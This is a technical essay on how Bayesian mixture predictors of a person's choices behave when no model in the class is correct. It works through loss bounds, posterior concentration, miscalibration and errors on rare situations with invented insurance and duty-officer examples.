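# Predicting a person with a Bayesian mixture when no model in the mixture is right

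## What the mixture is, and what it still guarantees when every model is wrong

Sequence prediction means assigning probabilities to the next item in a growing record, using the items already in it. The record may hold share prices, the letters of a text, or one person's choices, such as which messages she answers and which loan applications she turns down. A Bayesian mixture, an old tool for this problem, takes a weighted average of the predictions of candidate models of the person. After each choice, it shifts weight towards the models that had given that choice a high probability. Some programs only display the resulting forecast, but an imitator carries out the predicted choice in the person's place, so an error in its probabilities can lead to a wrong action.

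Most of the strong theorems about mixtures assume that one model in the mixture is exactly right, which is rarely plausible for models of people. A weaker guarantee holds without that assumption, and its proof takes two lines.

### Three models of a claims officer

An insurance officer reads claims one at a time and either pays or queries each one. A predictor might start with three models of her. The steady model gives "pay" a probability of 0.9 on every claim. The coin-toss model gives it 0.5. The repeat model gives 0.8 to whatever she did on the previous claim, and 0.5 to each option on the first claim. These three models make up the model class, which stays fixed from then on. Each model has a prior weight, a positive number set before any data arrive, and the weights add up to 1. In this example, the steady model gets 0.5 and the other two get 0.25 each.

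On the first claim the mixture gives "pay" the weighted average of the three predictions, 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.70. She pays. Bayes' rule now multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model gave to what she did, and divides the results by their sum so that they again add up to 1. The steady model moves to 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.70, or 0.643. The updated weights are the posterior, and they serve as the weights for the next prediction. If the officer pays, pays, queries and pays, the numbers run like this:

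| Decision | Probability the mixture gave it | Steady | Coin-toss | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before any claim) | – | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| pay | 0.700 | 0.643 | 0.179 | 0.179 |
| pay | 0.811 | 0.714 | 0.110 | 0.176 |
| query | 0.162 | 0.441 | 0.341 | 0.218 |
| pay | 0.611 | 0.650 | 0.279 | 0.071 |

The query lowers the steady model's weight a good deal, since that model had given it a probability of only 0.1, but one more payment restores most of the weight. If a model gives probability zero to something that then happens, its weight falls to zero and stays there. On the fifth claim, the mixture gives "pay" a probability of about 0.78.

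We can also get the same numbers by averaging the probabilities that the models give to whole sequences. The steady model gives this sequence a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0729, the coin-toss model gives it 0.0625 and the repeat model 0.016. Their average, using the prior weights, is 0.0561, which is also the product of the four probabilities in the table's second column. So the mixture is itself a probability model of whole sequences, like the models it averages.

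The log loss of a prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, measured in nats. A probability of 0.9 on the actual outcome gives a loss of 0.105 nats, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the total log loss on a sequence is minus the logarithm of the sequence's probability. Over the four claims, the mixture's total loss is 2.88 nats, compared with 2.62 for the steady model, 2.77 for the coin-toss model and 4.14 for the repeat model.

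Some of that loss may be unavoidable. If the officer really did toss a coin over each claim, even a predictor with her exact probabilities would lose 0.69 nats a time. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, takes this part out: it is the average extra log loss from predicting with a model instead of the person's true probabilities. With p for her probabilities and m for the model's, the KL divergence in one situation is

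KL = sum over choices of p(choice) × ln( p(choice) / m(choice) ),

and one then averages over the situations she meets. It comes to zero only when the model's probabilities agree with hers.

Suppose the officer actually pays every claim under £10,000 and queries the rest, and that one claim in twenty is £10,000 or more, with large and small claims arriving in random order. None of the three models takes the amount as an input. Her rule gives every decision a probability of 0 or 1, so its own log loss is zero and a model's KL divergence equals its average log loss. For the steady model that is 0.95 × 0.105 + 0.05 × 2.30, or 0.215 nats per claim. The figure is 0.355 for the repeat model and 0.693 for the coin-toss model.

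None of these is zero, so the class is misspecified, meaning it does not contain the person's true behaviour. The opposite of misspecification is realizability. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of obstacles to reasoning for agents that are part of the world they reason about, defines it as the true source of the observations having at least *some* probability in the prior. Hutter assumes realizability in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* when he proves that the mixture's probabilities converge to the true ones. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also assume it for an imitator that can ask the person what to do.

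A mixture can still predict well when the true model is not on its list. Ryabko (2019), in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*, points out that a mixture over all coins with a rational bias also predicts a coin with an irrational bias, because the list includes biases arbitrarily close to the true one. The officer's case is worse because no model in her class comes close.

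### Why the person is not on the list

To avoid leaving out the right model, Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 a mixture over every computable model, meaning every model whose probabilities a computer program can work out, with more weight for shorter programs. Nobody can run this predictor. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, explains that no program can list all the computable models and only those, so the standard construction also includes programs that stall partway, and its predictions can only be approximated, with no way to tell how far off the approximations still are. Sterkenburg also gives an argument, which goes back to Hilary Putnam in 1963, that every predictor a computer can run leaves out some computable behaviour. For any such predictor, a second program can run the predictor and then always make the choice to which the predictor gave a probability of 0.5 or less.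 This second program is computable, and against it the predictor loses at least 0.69 nats on every choice, for ever. Real predictors therefore use much smaller classes: programs with a limit on their running time, models with a short memory, or parametric families, whose members differ only in a few adjustable numbers.

Even for some of the smaller classes, the mixture takes too long to compute. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, studied a mixture that divides each program's weight by the number of steps the program takes, so slow programs get little weight. It can be computed in doubly exponential time, and they proved that it can't be computed in polynomial time. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) connects this difficulty to cryptography. Roughly, if the probabilities of a time-bounded universal mixture could be computed efficiently, then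 one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert, would not exist.

Models with short memories take much less computation. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) uses context tree weighting, an algorithm that averages over all "suffix trees" up to some depth D. A suffix tree predicts the next symbol in a binary record from at most the last D symbols. Computing the average tree by tree takes time that grows as 2^(2^D), which has more than 300 digits when D is 10. Context tree weighting computes the same average in time proportional to D. That speed makes this class of models attractive, and Ryabko complains that people often choose models more for ease of use than for fit to the task.

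One ordinary reason a person falls outside such a class is that the predictor doesn't see everything that influences her decisions. The officer hears a caller's voice or recognises a name, but the log records only her decision. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) deals with such variables, which influence an expert's decisions but are hidden from the imitator. Earlier choices partly reflect these variables, so the paper's method lets the prediction depend on the history. That helps if the hidden circumstance lasts, as a week of storm damage does, but it doesn't help with the size of the next claim when sizes arrive in random order.

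Her decisions can also depend on events too old for the model to take into account. A suffix tree of depth 20 cannot represent an officer who once paid out on a forged invoice and has queried that garage ever since. Standard models of how people learn from rewards have the same problem, because they reduce a person's past to a running estimate of what each option is worth. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* points to many observations that do not fit these models, including that single past events can have a disproportionate effect on behaviour.

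The person being predicted also changes over time. Ryabko's short-memory classes contain only stationary processes, in which a given run of choices has the same probability whenever it occurs. An officer's choices are not stationary when she is learning the job or gets a new manager. One can add models that change over time, but each has to specify how it changes, and she may change in a different way. If she sees the forecasts, she may even change because of them. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a road crew that sees a map of its own unfinished road and deliberately builds the road differently, which is Putnam's construction carried out by people.

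### The bound that survives

*Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* (2016) describes a statistician who has a large model class but "little hope" that the data come from it. She can enlarge the class, or she can stop trying to match the truth and ask how much worse she will do than the models in her class on any sequence. No predictor, computable or not, can guarantee low loss on every sequence, because for each predictor there is some sequence of two-way choices on which its loss averages at least 0.69 nats per choice. This does not rule out a guarantee relative to the models in her class.

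Write x for the whole sequence of choices so far, mᵢ(x) for the probability that model i gives it, wᵢ for that model's prior weight and M(x) for the mixture's probability. Then

M(x) = w₁m₁(x) + w₂m₂(x) + … ≥ wᵢmᵢ(x),

because the terms left out on the right are never negative. Taking minus the logarithm of both ends gives

−ln M(x) ≤ −ln mᵢ(x) + ln(1/wᵢ).

The left side is the mixture's total log loss, and the first term on the right is model i's. So the mixture loses at most ln(1/wᵢ) nats more than model i over the whole sequence, however long it is. Sterkenburg calls this result optimality, and *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) derives it in the same few steps. The argument doesn't depend on the person's true behaviour, so the inequality holds on every sequence and for every model in the class at once, including whichever turns out best. In the four-claim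 example, the mixture lost 0.26 nats more than the steady model, within the bound of ln 2, or 0.69.

We can add a fourth model to the officer's class that does take the amount as an input. It gives 0.99 to "query" at £10,000 or more and 0.99 to "pay" below that. Whoever built the class thought this model far-fetched and gave it a prior weight of 1/1,000,000. Its allowance, the most the mixture can lose beyond the model's own loss, is therefore ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. Over 10,000 claims the model loses about 100 nats, so the mixture loses at most about 114, while the steady model loses about 2,150. The allowance is the same for ten claims as for ten million, and over 10,000 claims it comes to 0.0014 nats per claim. With a billion equally weighted models, it would still be only 20.7 nats. The main argument for long lists is that including a model someone has thought of adds very little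 loss, however small its weight, if there is enough compute to run it.

Ryabko gives the bound in an average form, which measures the mixture against the person herself. Let p be her true distribution over sequences, whatever that is. Average both sides of the inequality over the sequences she would produce, and take off her own unavoidable loss:

E[ ln( p(x)/M(x) ) ] ≤ E[ ln( p(x)/mᵢ(x) ) ] + ln(1/wᵢ).

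Here E is the average under p. The mixture's total KL divergence from the person is at most that of any model in the class plus the same constant. This constant does not depend on where the data come from, which Ryabko warns can take a while to understand because one expects it to depend on the source.

With only the original three models, the steady one is off by 0.215 nats per claim, so after 10,000 claims the mixture may be about 2,150 nats behind the officer's own probabilities, plus a negligible 0.69. The 2,150 nats arise because none of the three models takes the amount into account, and the bound doesn't guarantee that more data will reduce the 0.215 nats per claim.

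The argument applies only to a model with positive weight. In the family of all models of the form "pays with probability q", with a smooth prior over q, each single value of q has weight zero, so ln(1/w) is infinite. The mixture's extra loss is often still small. Laplace's rule, which gives "pay" a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k payments in n claims, is the mixture over all values of q with a uniform prior. Its total loss exceeds that of the best q by at most ln(n + 1), or 9.2 nats after 10,000 claims. But Ryabko constructs a class for which every Bayesian mixture can fall behind the best member by a fixed amount per choice, even though some other predictor does not. This can happen only with a class too large to put in a numbered list.

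The bound limits the total loss, but much of that loss may fall on a single claim. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, show that guarantees for a whole sequence need not hold for a selected part of it, even for Solomonoff's ideal mixture. When a program of k bits generates the entire sequence, the mixture's error probabilities add up to at most k ln 2 plus a constant. But a program may fix only some of the positions and leave the rest arbitrary, as in a sequence where each second bit copies the one before it. An officer who handles one kind of claim by strict rule and the others on a whim would produce a record like this. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had already shown that the error probabilities at the fixed positions shrink to zero, but Bauwens and Kuznetsov found a pattern for which they still add up without limit.

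### What a low log loss leaves open

Demski and Garrabrant state the same bound, then list what can go wrong without realizability even though the loss is bounded. The posterior can oscillate forever, the forecasts can be miscalibrated, and an estimated average can be off by any amount. The predictor can also be wrong about hidden variables and may fail to work out what causes what. They add that the known optimality results about the *actions* of AIXI, an idealised agent that acts on Solomonoff's mixture, all assume realizability. They give no worked examples of the failures they list, but small ones are easy to build.

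Suppose the officer decides each claim by tossing a fair coin, and the class contains just two models with equal prior weight, one giving "pay" a probability of 0.75 and the other 0.25. Each payment multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.75 model by 3, and each query divides them by 3. After 100 claims, a surplus of ten payments or ten queries is not unusual, and it puts the odds at 3^10, or about 59,000 to 1, in favour of one model. The surplus will keep reversing, so the posterior puts nearly all its weight on one model for most of the record but never settles on either.

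The mixture is also miscalibrated in the same example. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 75% chance, about three quarters of them happen. Most of the time, this mixture gives about 75% to one of the two options, but the officer takes that option only half the time. Its total log loss still never exceeds the better model's by more than 0.69 nats, as the bound guarantees.

A model can forecast an average badly even when its log loss is almost as low as possible. Suppose the models predict the amount of each payment, and one of them is perfect except that it gives a one-in-a-million chance to a payment of £1 billion that never occurs. This flaw adds only about a millionth of a nat per claim to the model's log loss, but it makes its forecast of the average payment £1,000 too high. A larger imaginary payment could make the error arbitrarily large.

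A model can gain weight even when the hidden variables or causes it assumes aren't real. Suppose large claims arrive in batches after storms, so the officer queries claims in runs. The repeat model can gain weight from this, and so can a model with a hidden "suspicious mood" that comes and goes, because both predict runs. But she has no such moods, and her last decision doesn't influence the next. The mistake does little harm to the predictions while the batches keep coming. If the office starts shuffling the queue, the runs stop, but the repeat model keeps predicting them.

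## Finding the model on which the posterior settles

The loss bound guarantees that the mixture's total loss stays close to that of its best model. It doesn't identify that model, but the posterior usually does. As the record grows, nearly all the weight moves to the KL-closest model, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the person. The mixture then makes practically the same predictions as that model, including the same mistakes.

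### Why the weight moves

Each choice multiplies the odds between two models by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to it. Taking logarithms gives, for models i and j,

ln(posterior odds, i to j) = ln(wᵢ/wⱼ) + sum over past choices of ln( mᵢ(choice) / mⱼ(choice) ).

Suppose the person's choices are independent draws from one fixed distribution p. By the law of large numbers, the average of the terms in the sum then approaches their expected value under p. Writing p into the fraction, above and below, splits that value into two parts:

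average of ln(mᵢ/mⱼ) = average of ln(p/mⱼ) − average of ln(p/mᵢ) = KLⱼ − KLᵢ.

The log odds therefore drift towards the closer model, at a rate equal to the difference between the two KL divergences.

The claims officer with the £10,000 rule is an easy case to check. Large claims arrive at random, one in twenty, so if the amount is ignored, her decisions look like independent draws with a 95% chance of "pay". Each payment raises the log odds of the steady model against the coin-toss model by ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.588, and each query lowers them by 1.609. The average gain per claim is 0.95 × 0.588 − 0.05 × 1.609, or 0.478 nats, which is also the difference between the two KL divergences, 0.693 and 0.215. After 100 claims the log odds have risen by about 48 nats, give or take 5, and the odds favour the steady model by around 10^21 to 1. The expected gain grows in proportion to the number of claims,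 while the random variation grows only with the square root of that number, so chance matters less as claims accumulate.

The prior weights delay this outcome but don't change it. The far-fetched model that uses the amount started with a weight of one in a million, 13.1 nats behind the steady model. It gains 0.205 nats per claim on average, so it catches up after about 64 claims.

Subtracting one KL divergence from the other also cancels the unavoidable loss in predicting the officer, so posterior odds only compare models with each other. Odds of 10^21 to 1 for the steady model are not evidence that it predicts well, and here it is wrong about every large claim.

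The KL-closest model is also not always the one whose best guess is right most often. A model that gives "pay" a probability of 0.9999 makes the same best guess as the steady model on every claim. But its loss is 9.2 nats on each query, so its average loss is 0.46 nats, compared with 0.215 for the steady model. Jewson (2026) points out in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that log loss grows without limit as the probability given to an event shrinks, so a single outlying observation can change which model is closest.

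### From two models to infinitely many

When the list of models is finite and one model is closest, the pairwise argument is enough, because the odds of every other model against the closest one go to zero. Berk proved a more general theorem in 1966. In the version given in *Pathwise Concentration Bounds for Bayesian Beliefs* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2021), the data are independent draws from one distribution, and with probability 1 the posterior weight within any fixed distance of the *set* of KL-closest models tends to 1. Several models can be equally close, and the theorem does not determine how the weight is divided among them.

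Maximum likelihood, a non-Bayesian method that picks the parameter value that best fits the data, also converges to the KL-closest value when the model is wrong. Statisticians call this value the pseudo-true parameter. According to *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (Fortunati, Gini and colleagues, 2017), Akaike noted this convergence in 1972.

In an infinite class, the models near the closest one may have too little prior weight between them. There may also be so many bad models that some of them fit the data by luck. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, rule out both problems with explicit conditions. They assume independent draws from one distribution and a closest model p* at a finite KL divergence from it, along with a technical condition that keeps the average of p/p* finite for every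 model p in the class. They then take a distance ε that shrinks as the number of observations n grows, slowly enough that nε² still goes to infinity, and ask for two things:

prior weight of the models nearly as good as p* ≥ e^(−Lnε²), for some constant L,

number of sets needed to cover the models further away ≤ e^(nε²).

A model p counts as nearly as good as p* if ln(p*/p) and its square both average at most ε² under the true distribution. The covering sets must be convex, meaning they contain every average of their members, and the data must separate each set from p* at an exponential rate. Under these conditions, the total posterior weight of the models further than a constant multiple of ε from p* tends to zero.

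The first condition is easy to check for the family "pays with probability q" with a uniform prior. The closest value for the officer is q = 0.95. The KL divergence rises roughly with the square of the distance from that value, so the nearly-as-good models fill an interval whose width is proportional to ε, and the uniform prior gives them weight proportional to ε too. This is enough to meet the condition if ε is about √(ln n / n), or 0.03 after 10,000 claims.

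A model can be wrong in one part and still be right in others. Kleijn and van der Vaart apply their theorem to regression, which estimates how the average of one quantity depends on others. They conclude that a model with bell-shaped errors can still give the right average even if the real errors have a different shape. A predictor of payment amounts could thus learn what the officer pays on average for each kind of claim and still be wrong about how much her payments vary.

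### When choices depend on earlier choices

People's choices are rarely independent draws. For infinite classes and dependent data, *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) refers to a 2009 paper by Shalizi. Its own extension, which it describes as preliminary, covers observations that are independent but don't all have the same distribution.

With a finite class, we needed independence only to make the average of the terms in the log-odds formula converge. If storms come and go at a steady long-run rate, that average can converge even though the officer's queries bunch together. When it does, the weight goes to the model with the lowest long-run loss per claim.

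The officer's behaviour may also change so that it has no long-run average, or has one that doesn't help predict the next claim. Suppose the class contains only the steady and coin-toss models, and the officer pays 90% of claims at random. The steady model gains an average of 0.368 nats per claim on the coin-toss model, or 368 nats after 1,000 claims. Then a new manager arrives, and the officer starts paying only half of claims. The coin-toss model now gains an average of 0.511 nats per claim, so it needs about 720 claims to catch up. For most of that time, the mixture still gives "pay" a probability of about 0.9.

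We can still say something about every possible record, with no assumption about the person. Let b be the model with the lowest total loss on the record so far, after t choices. If another model's total loss is more than εt nats higher, its odds against b are at most the prior odds times e^(−εt). Adding up all such models gives

total posterior weight of the models worse than b by more than ε per choice ≤ e^(−εt) / w_b.

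If b has a prior weight of one in a million and ε is 0.05, then after 400 choices all the models that much worse than b have at most 0.2% of the weight in total.

Fudenberg and colleagues prove a result of this kind for infinite classes too. They compare each model with the frequencies observed in the record and show that, for any α below 1,

posterior weight of the models more than ε above the smallest KL divergence ≤ e^(−αεt) / A(ε).

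The constant A(ε) depends on the class and on a lower limit for the prior weight near each of its members. The inequality holds on every record to which the models give positive probability, including one in which the person changes her mind or reacts to the forecasts. It requires a finite number of possible outcomes and models that treat the outcomes as independent draws. The economists extend it to models in which the next outcome depends on the last one, provided the models agree on which transitions are impossible. They also use it to add a rate to Berk's theorem, showing that with independent draws the posterior weight away from the closest models shrinks exponentially, except on a set of records whose total probability also shrinks exponentially.

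The theorem's guarantee concerns the models that fit the past best. For about 720 claims after the new manager arrives, the steady model still fits the past best, so the slow reaction is consistent with the theorem.

### Two models at the same distance

If two models are equally far from the person, the log odds between them have no drift, as with the coin-tossing officer in the earlier example. Suppose the coin is fair and two models with equal prior weight give heads probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. Each has a KL divergence of ½ ln(9/8), or 0.059 nats per flip. Heads doubles the odds in favour of the 2/3 model and tails halves them, so the log odds move randomly up or down in steps of ln 2, or 0.69.

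After n such steps the typical distance from even odds is √n × ln 2. For 10,000 flips that is 69 nats, or odds of about 10^30 to 1. The chance that one model has more than 99% of the weight at that point is above 94%. The mixture therefore predicts heads with a probability very close to 1/3 or 2/3 most of the time, and it keeps switching between the two. The lead changes about 40 times on average in 10,000 flips, mostly in quick clusters separated by long stretches without a change. In roughly one record in five, a single model leads for more than 97% of the flips, so the posterior appears to have settled.

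Fudenberg and colleagues give a deterministic example in which the outcomes alternate between 1 and 0. One model gives 1 a probability of 1/4 and the other gives it 3/4. The odds start even, move to 3 to 1 in favour of the 3/4 model after each 1, and return to even after each 0. After every odd-numbered outcome, the 3/4 model alone is closest to the record, but its weight never exceeds 3/4. Their theorem therefore concerns all the models within ε of the minimum, not just the closest one.

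Near-ties can cause the same trouble even if the closest model is unique. Ramamoorthi and colleagues give two examples of why Kleijn and van der Vaart need more than prior weight on models with nearly minimal KL divergence. A prior can put weight on such models and still give none to the neighbourhood of the closest one. Even if that neighbourhood has weight, the posterior may not settle there.

The fair coin gives a simple example of both. Let the class contain the model 1/3 and the models 2/3 + 1/4, 2/3 + 1/5, 2/3 + 1/6 and so on, but not 2/3 itself. The 1/3 model is the single closest model, though the others include models with KL divergences arbitrarily close to its own. If the prior gives all its weight to the others, the posterior can never move to 1/3. Suppose instead that 1/3 gets half the prior weight and the rest is divided among the models 2/3 + 1/k in proportion to 1/k². Whenever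 heads are well ahead, nearly all the posterior weight still moves to models just above 2/3, so the posterior never settles. Kleijn and van der Vaart's covering condition excludes this class because no fixed rate separates the models just above 2/3 from the 1/3 model.

### The closest member and the closest average

A fixed equal average of the 1/3 and 2/3 models gives heads a probability of 0.5 on every flip, which is correct. The Bayesian mixture of the same models, with equal prior weights, has a total log loss about 560 nats higher over 10,000 flips. The two predictors agree on the first flip, but after that Bayes' rule changes the mixture's weights. Those weights represent uncertainty about which single model produced the whole record, and the data remove that uncertainty even when neither model produced it.

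This can happen without a tie. Suppose the coin comes up heads 60% of the time. The 2/3 model is now closer and gains 0.139 nats per flip on the 1/3 model, on average, so the posterior settles on it. Its predictions are still off by an average of 0.0097 nats per flip, or 97 nats over 10,000 flips. A fixed average with 80% of the weight on the 2/3 model and 20% on the 1/3 model would be exactly right, but the posterior finds only the closest single model.

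A person with two habits can produce this pattern. For example, an officer might pay a third of claims when she is careful and two thirds when she is relaxed, and switch habits at random between claims. The class contains an accurate model of each habit, but neither model describes her behavior as a whole, and the mixture usually predicts as if she had only one habit.

If each habit lasts a whole day of 50 claims, the equal average is no longer exactly right, because the morning's decisions help predict the afternoon's. The mixture hardly benefits from this. A day of one habit moves the log odds by about 11.6 nats. After 200 days, with the habit chosen at random each day, the typical lead is around 176 nats, and reversing it would take about fifteen straight days of the other habit.

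The problem disappears in a convex class, because every average of members is also a member. The proof by Ramamoorthi and colleagues also relies on convexity. They show that a convex set of models loses all its posterior weight if every model in it is worse than the closest model by a fixed margin, provided the prior gives weight to models nearly as good as the closest one. The set's blended prediction is always one of its own members, so the set as a whole falls behind the closest model at every step. The blended prediction of a non-convex set may be better than any of its members. The argument then fails, and the posterior could miss a good model in its own class.

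One could add the averages to the class as extra models. For two models, the 99 averages with weights from 1% to 99% in whole percentages would add an allowance of only 4.6 nats if they shared the prior equally. For twenty models, there are about 5 × 10^21 such averages. Their allowance would still be only 50 nats, but no computer could run that many models. A method called stacking instead fits the averaging weights directly.

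### A narrow posterior of the wrong width

When a model has a parameter that can take any value in a range, such as q, the posterior usually ends up as a narrow bell curve. By the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, if the model is correct, the curve centres on the true value and its width matches how much the best-fitting value would vary from one record to another. A 95% credible interval, which holds 95% of the posterior weight, therefore covers the true value in about 95% of records.

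Jewson reviews what happens when the model is wrong. The curve still narrows, now around the KL-closest value, but its width no longer matches the variation between records. For one parameter, let H be the average curvature of the log loss at the closest value, and V the variance of its slope from one observation to the next. After n observations the two variances are about

posterior: 1/(nH), best-fitting value across records: V/(nH²).

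Statisticians call the expression on the right the sandwich formula because, with several parameters, the matrix for V is between two copies of the inverse of H. If the model is right, V equals H and the two variances are equal.

Suppose claims come in batches of ten after each storm, and the officer pays or queries each whole batch at random with equal probability. The model assumes that she decides each claim separately and pays with probability q. It comes closest to her behaviour at q = 0.5. With a batch as one observation, H is 40 and V is 400. After 100 batches the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.016, as if she had made 1,000 separate decisions. She has made only 100, so the best-fitting q varies between records with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the 95% interval covers 0.5 in only about 46% of records. If she instead strictly alternated between "pay" and "query", the best-fitting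 q would hardly vary and the interval would be much too wide.

The predictions would still be wrong if the interval had the correct width, because the interval only describes uncertainty about which value of q is closest. For the officer with the £10,000 rule, the posterior after 10,000 claims is centred near 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.002, which is the correct width for independent draws. Yet the mixture gives "pay" a probability of 0.95 on a £50,000 claim that she is certain to query. More data would narrow the interval without reducing that error.

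### Where some mixture is optimal and where none is

Whether a well-chosen prior can make the mixture as good as any other predictor depends on whether the person is in the model class.

In the realizable case, the person is a member of the class of models. *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* measures a predictor by its long-run average KL divergence from the person, in the worst case over the members she might be. For any class, however large or unstructured, some mixture over a countable list of its members achieves the lowest value possible for any predictor. A countable list is enough because there are only finitely many possible records of each length, and a modest number of members covers the records that matter.

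Ryabko (2018), in *Finite-time optimality of Bayesian predictors*, adds a version for finite records. For any predictor, there is a mixture whose expected total loss after n choices exceeds the predictor's by less than 8 ln n nats plus slower-growing terms. This holds for every n, whichever member of the class is true. The main term is 74 nats after 10,000 choices, or 0.007 nats per choice. He also shows that no constant can replace the logarithm for all classes. The proof establishes that a good prior exists, but Ryabko calls a general method for finding one perhaps the most important step still missing.

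When the person is outside the class, a good prior may not exist. Ryabko (2016), in *Things Bayes can't do*, proves this with a class built from a coin that lands heads with probability 1/3. The class contains one model for each infinite sequence in which the share of heads approaches 1/3 at a suitable speed. Each model gives the coin's probabilities as long as the record matches its sequence. After the first mismatch, it predicts a third symbol, "2", forever.

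When the data is one of these sequences, the model built on it loses 0.637 nats per flip on average, and so does the plain 1/3 coin. A predictor made from the plain coin and two simple additions does about as well as the best model in the class on any data. A Bayesian mixture over the class can't, because it has to divide its prior weight among a vast number of sequences. After T flips, the models that still agree with the record typically hold only about e^(−0.637T) of the prior weight, and each of them has given the record a probability of about e^(−0.637T). The mixture's probability for the record is the product of the two, so it loses about 1.27 nats per flip, twice as much as the best model. Guessing evenly among the three symbols would lose only 1.10.

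No choice of prior avoids this. Ryabko argues that other ways of combining the members also fail, because each member already gives its own sequence so little probability that any further reduction is too much. The successful predictor has to come from outside the class. The example is artificial, since each of its models becomes useless once the data depart from one exact history. It also requires a class too large to list, so it does not apply to a predictor that averages over a few thousand models.

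Whether a more natural large class causes trouble depends on the class. *On the Relation between Realizable and Nonrealizable Cases of the Sequence Prediction* (Ryabko, 2010) shows that the class of models with finite memory does not. The finite-memory models whose probabilities are all fractions can be put in a numbered list, and they come arbitrarily close to all the others. A mixture over that list predicts as well in the long run as any finite-memory model, on any data.

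No predictor can match the best member of the class of all stationary processes, which need not have a finite memory, on every sequence. For every sequence of 0s and 1s, Ryabko constructs a stationary process that loses only ln 1.5, or 0.41 nats, per symbol on it in the long run. But any predictor loses at least 0.69 nats per symbol on some such sequence, so it must lose 0.29 nats per symbol more than some member there. If the person's behavior does follow a stationary process, a predictor exists whose average error shrinks to zero.

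Ryabko concludes in *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* that it is better to choose a class large enough to include the source of the data, even if the lowest achievable error is then above zero. A modeller can do this by leaving the parts they don't understand completely arbitrary. For the officer, one might model her decisions after storms and allow any sequence for the rest. Bayesian prediction is then optimal in the worst case, but the error in that case may still be large. If every decision is left arbitrary, the class includes any person, and the best guarantee is an error of 0.69 nats per choice, the same as for predicting a coin toss.

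## Working out the errors on rare but important choices

The KL-closest model can be badly wrong in some situations, as the claims officer's steady model was on large claims, which were one in twenty. In rarer situations, a model can make even bigger mistakes and still be the closest. The harm those mistakes do doesn't affect which model is closest.

### Splitting the divergence by situation

Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, writes out the KL divergence for a sequence of two symbols. It equals the divergence on the first symbol plus the average divergence on the second, taken over first symbols drawn from the true distribution. Repeating this step extends the sum to a record of any length. Each choice adds the divergence between the person's probabilities and the model's, averaged over the situations she might be in by then.

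We can then group the terms by situation. Let d(s) be the share of her choices that she makes in situation s, and let KL(s) be the divergence between her probabilities and the model's in that situation. Then

total KL over n choices = n × sum over situations of d(s) × KL(s).

In *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets*, Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey (2025) derive the same kind of sum for robots that learn from human demonstrations, with one term for each kind of behaviour. They warn that a behaviour's frequency may not reflect its importance, since rare behaviours may be the ones that keep people safe.

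The sum depends on how often each situation occurs and on the two sets of probabilities, but not on what happens after a wrong choice. *Where Small Mistakes Matter* (2026) calls a state critical if success at the task depends heavily on the action taken there, and notes that the usual imitation loss gives every recorded state equal weight, critical or not. A decision on which lives depend therefore counts as one choice, just as a decision about a parking permit does.

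If the person's true behaviour is in the class, these weights don't affect which model is closest, because the true model has a divergence of zero in every situation. In a misspecified class, one model may be better in common situations and another in rare ones, and which is closest overall then depends on how often each situation occurs. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) takes the model with the smallest frequency-weighted average divergence as the best one, and concludes that maximum likelihood is advisable even for misspecified models. This advice is reasonable if an error matters in proportion to how often it occurs.

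A low average also guarantees little about a rare situation. No term in the sum is negative, so a single term can't exceed the whole. As Parekh and colleagues note, this gives

KL(s) ≤ average KL per choice / d(s).

If a situation makes up one choice in 1,000, an average divergence of 0.004 nats per choice allows a divergence of up to 4 nats in that situation.

### A duty officer who escalates alarms

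The numbers in this example are invented. A duty officer either escalates each call to a manager or deals with it herself. One call in 1,000 is an alarm. She escalates 95% of alarms and 1% of routine calls. The class contains two models of her, with equal prior weight. Model A predicts that she escalates 1.1% of calls, whether alarm or routine, which is close to her overall rate. Model B predicts the correct rate for alarms but too high a rate for routine calls.

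| | Officer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalates routine calls | 1% | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| Escalates alarms | 95% | 1.1% | 95% |
| KL divergence on a routine call (nats) | – | 0.00005 | 0.0060 |
| KL divergence on an alarm (nats) | – | 4.09 | 0 |
| Average KL divergence per call (nats) | – | 0.0041 | 0.0059 |

Model A has the lower average, so it is the KL-closest model. Over 100,000 calls, the routine calls move the log odds about 590 nats towards A, and the 100 or so alarms move them about 409 nats back towards B. A finishes 181 nats ahead on average, with a standard deviation of about 51, so it has almost all the posterior weight. If the mixture's predictions are carried out at that point, about 99 of the next 100 alarms won't reach a manager, whereas the officer would have held back five.

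With less data, the outcome is uncertain. After 10,000 calls, A's average lead is 18 nats with a standard deviation of 16, and B is still ahead in roughly one record in eight. A record with unusually many alarms favours B. The mixture becomes more likely to ignore alarms as the record grows.

Someone choosing between the two models would want to know how much harm each kind of error does. Over 100,000 calls, A fails to escalate about 94 alarms that the officer would have escalated, and B makes about 1,400 more unnecessary escalations than A. If a missed alarm does more than 15 times as much harm as an unnecessary escalation, B is the better choice. But A has the lower log loss however much harm a missed alarm does. Updating with a smaller learning rate would shrink A's lead without reversing it, while counting each alarm one and a half times would put B ahead.

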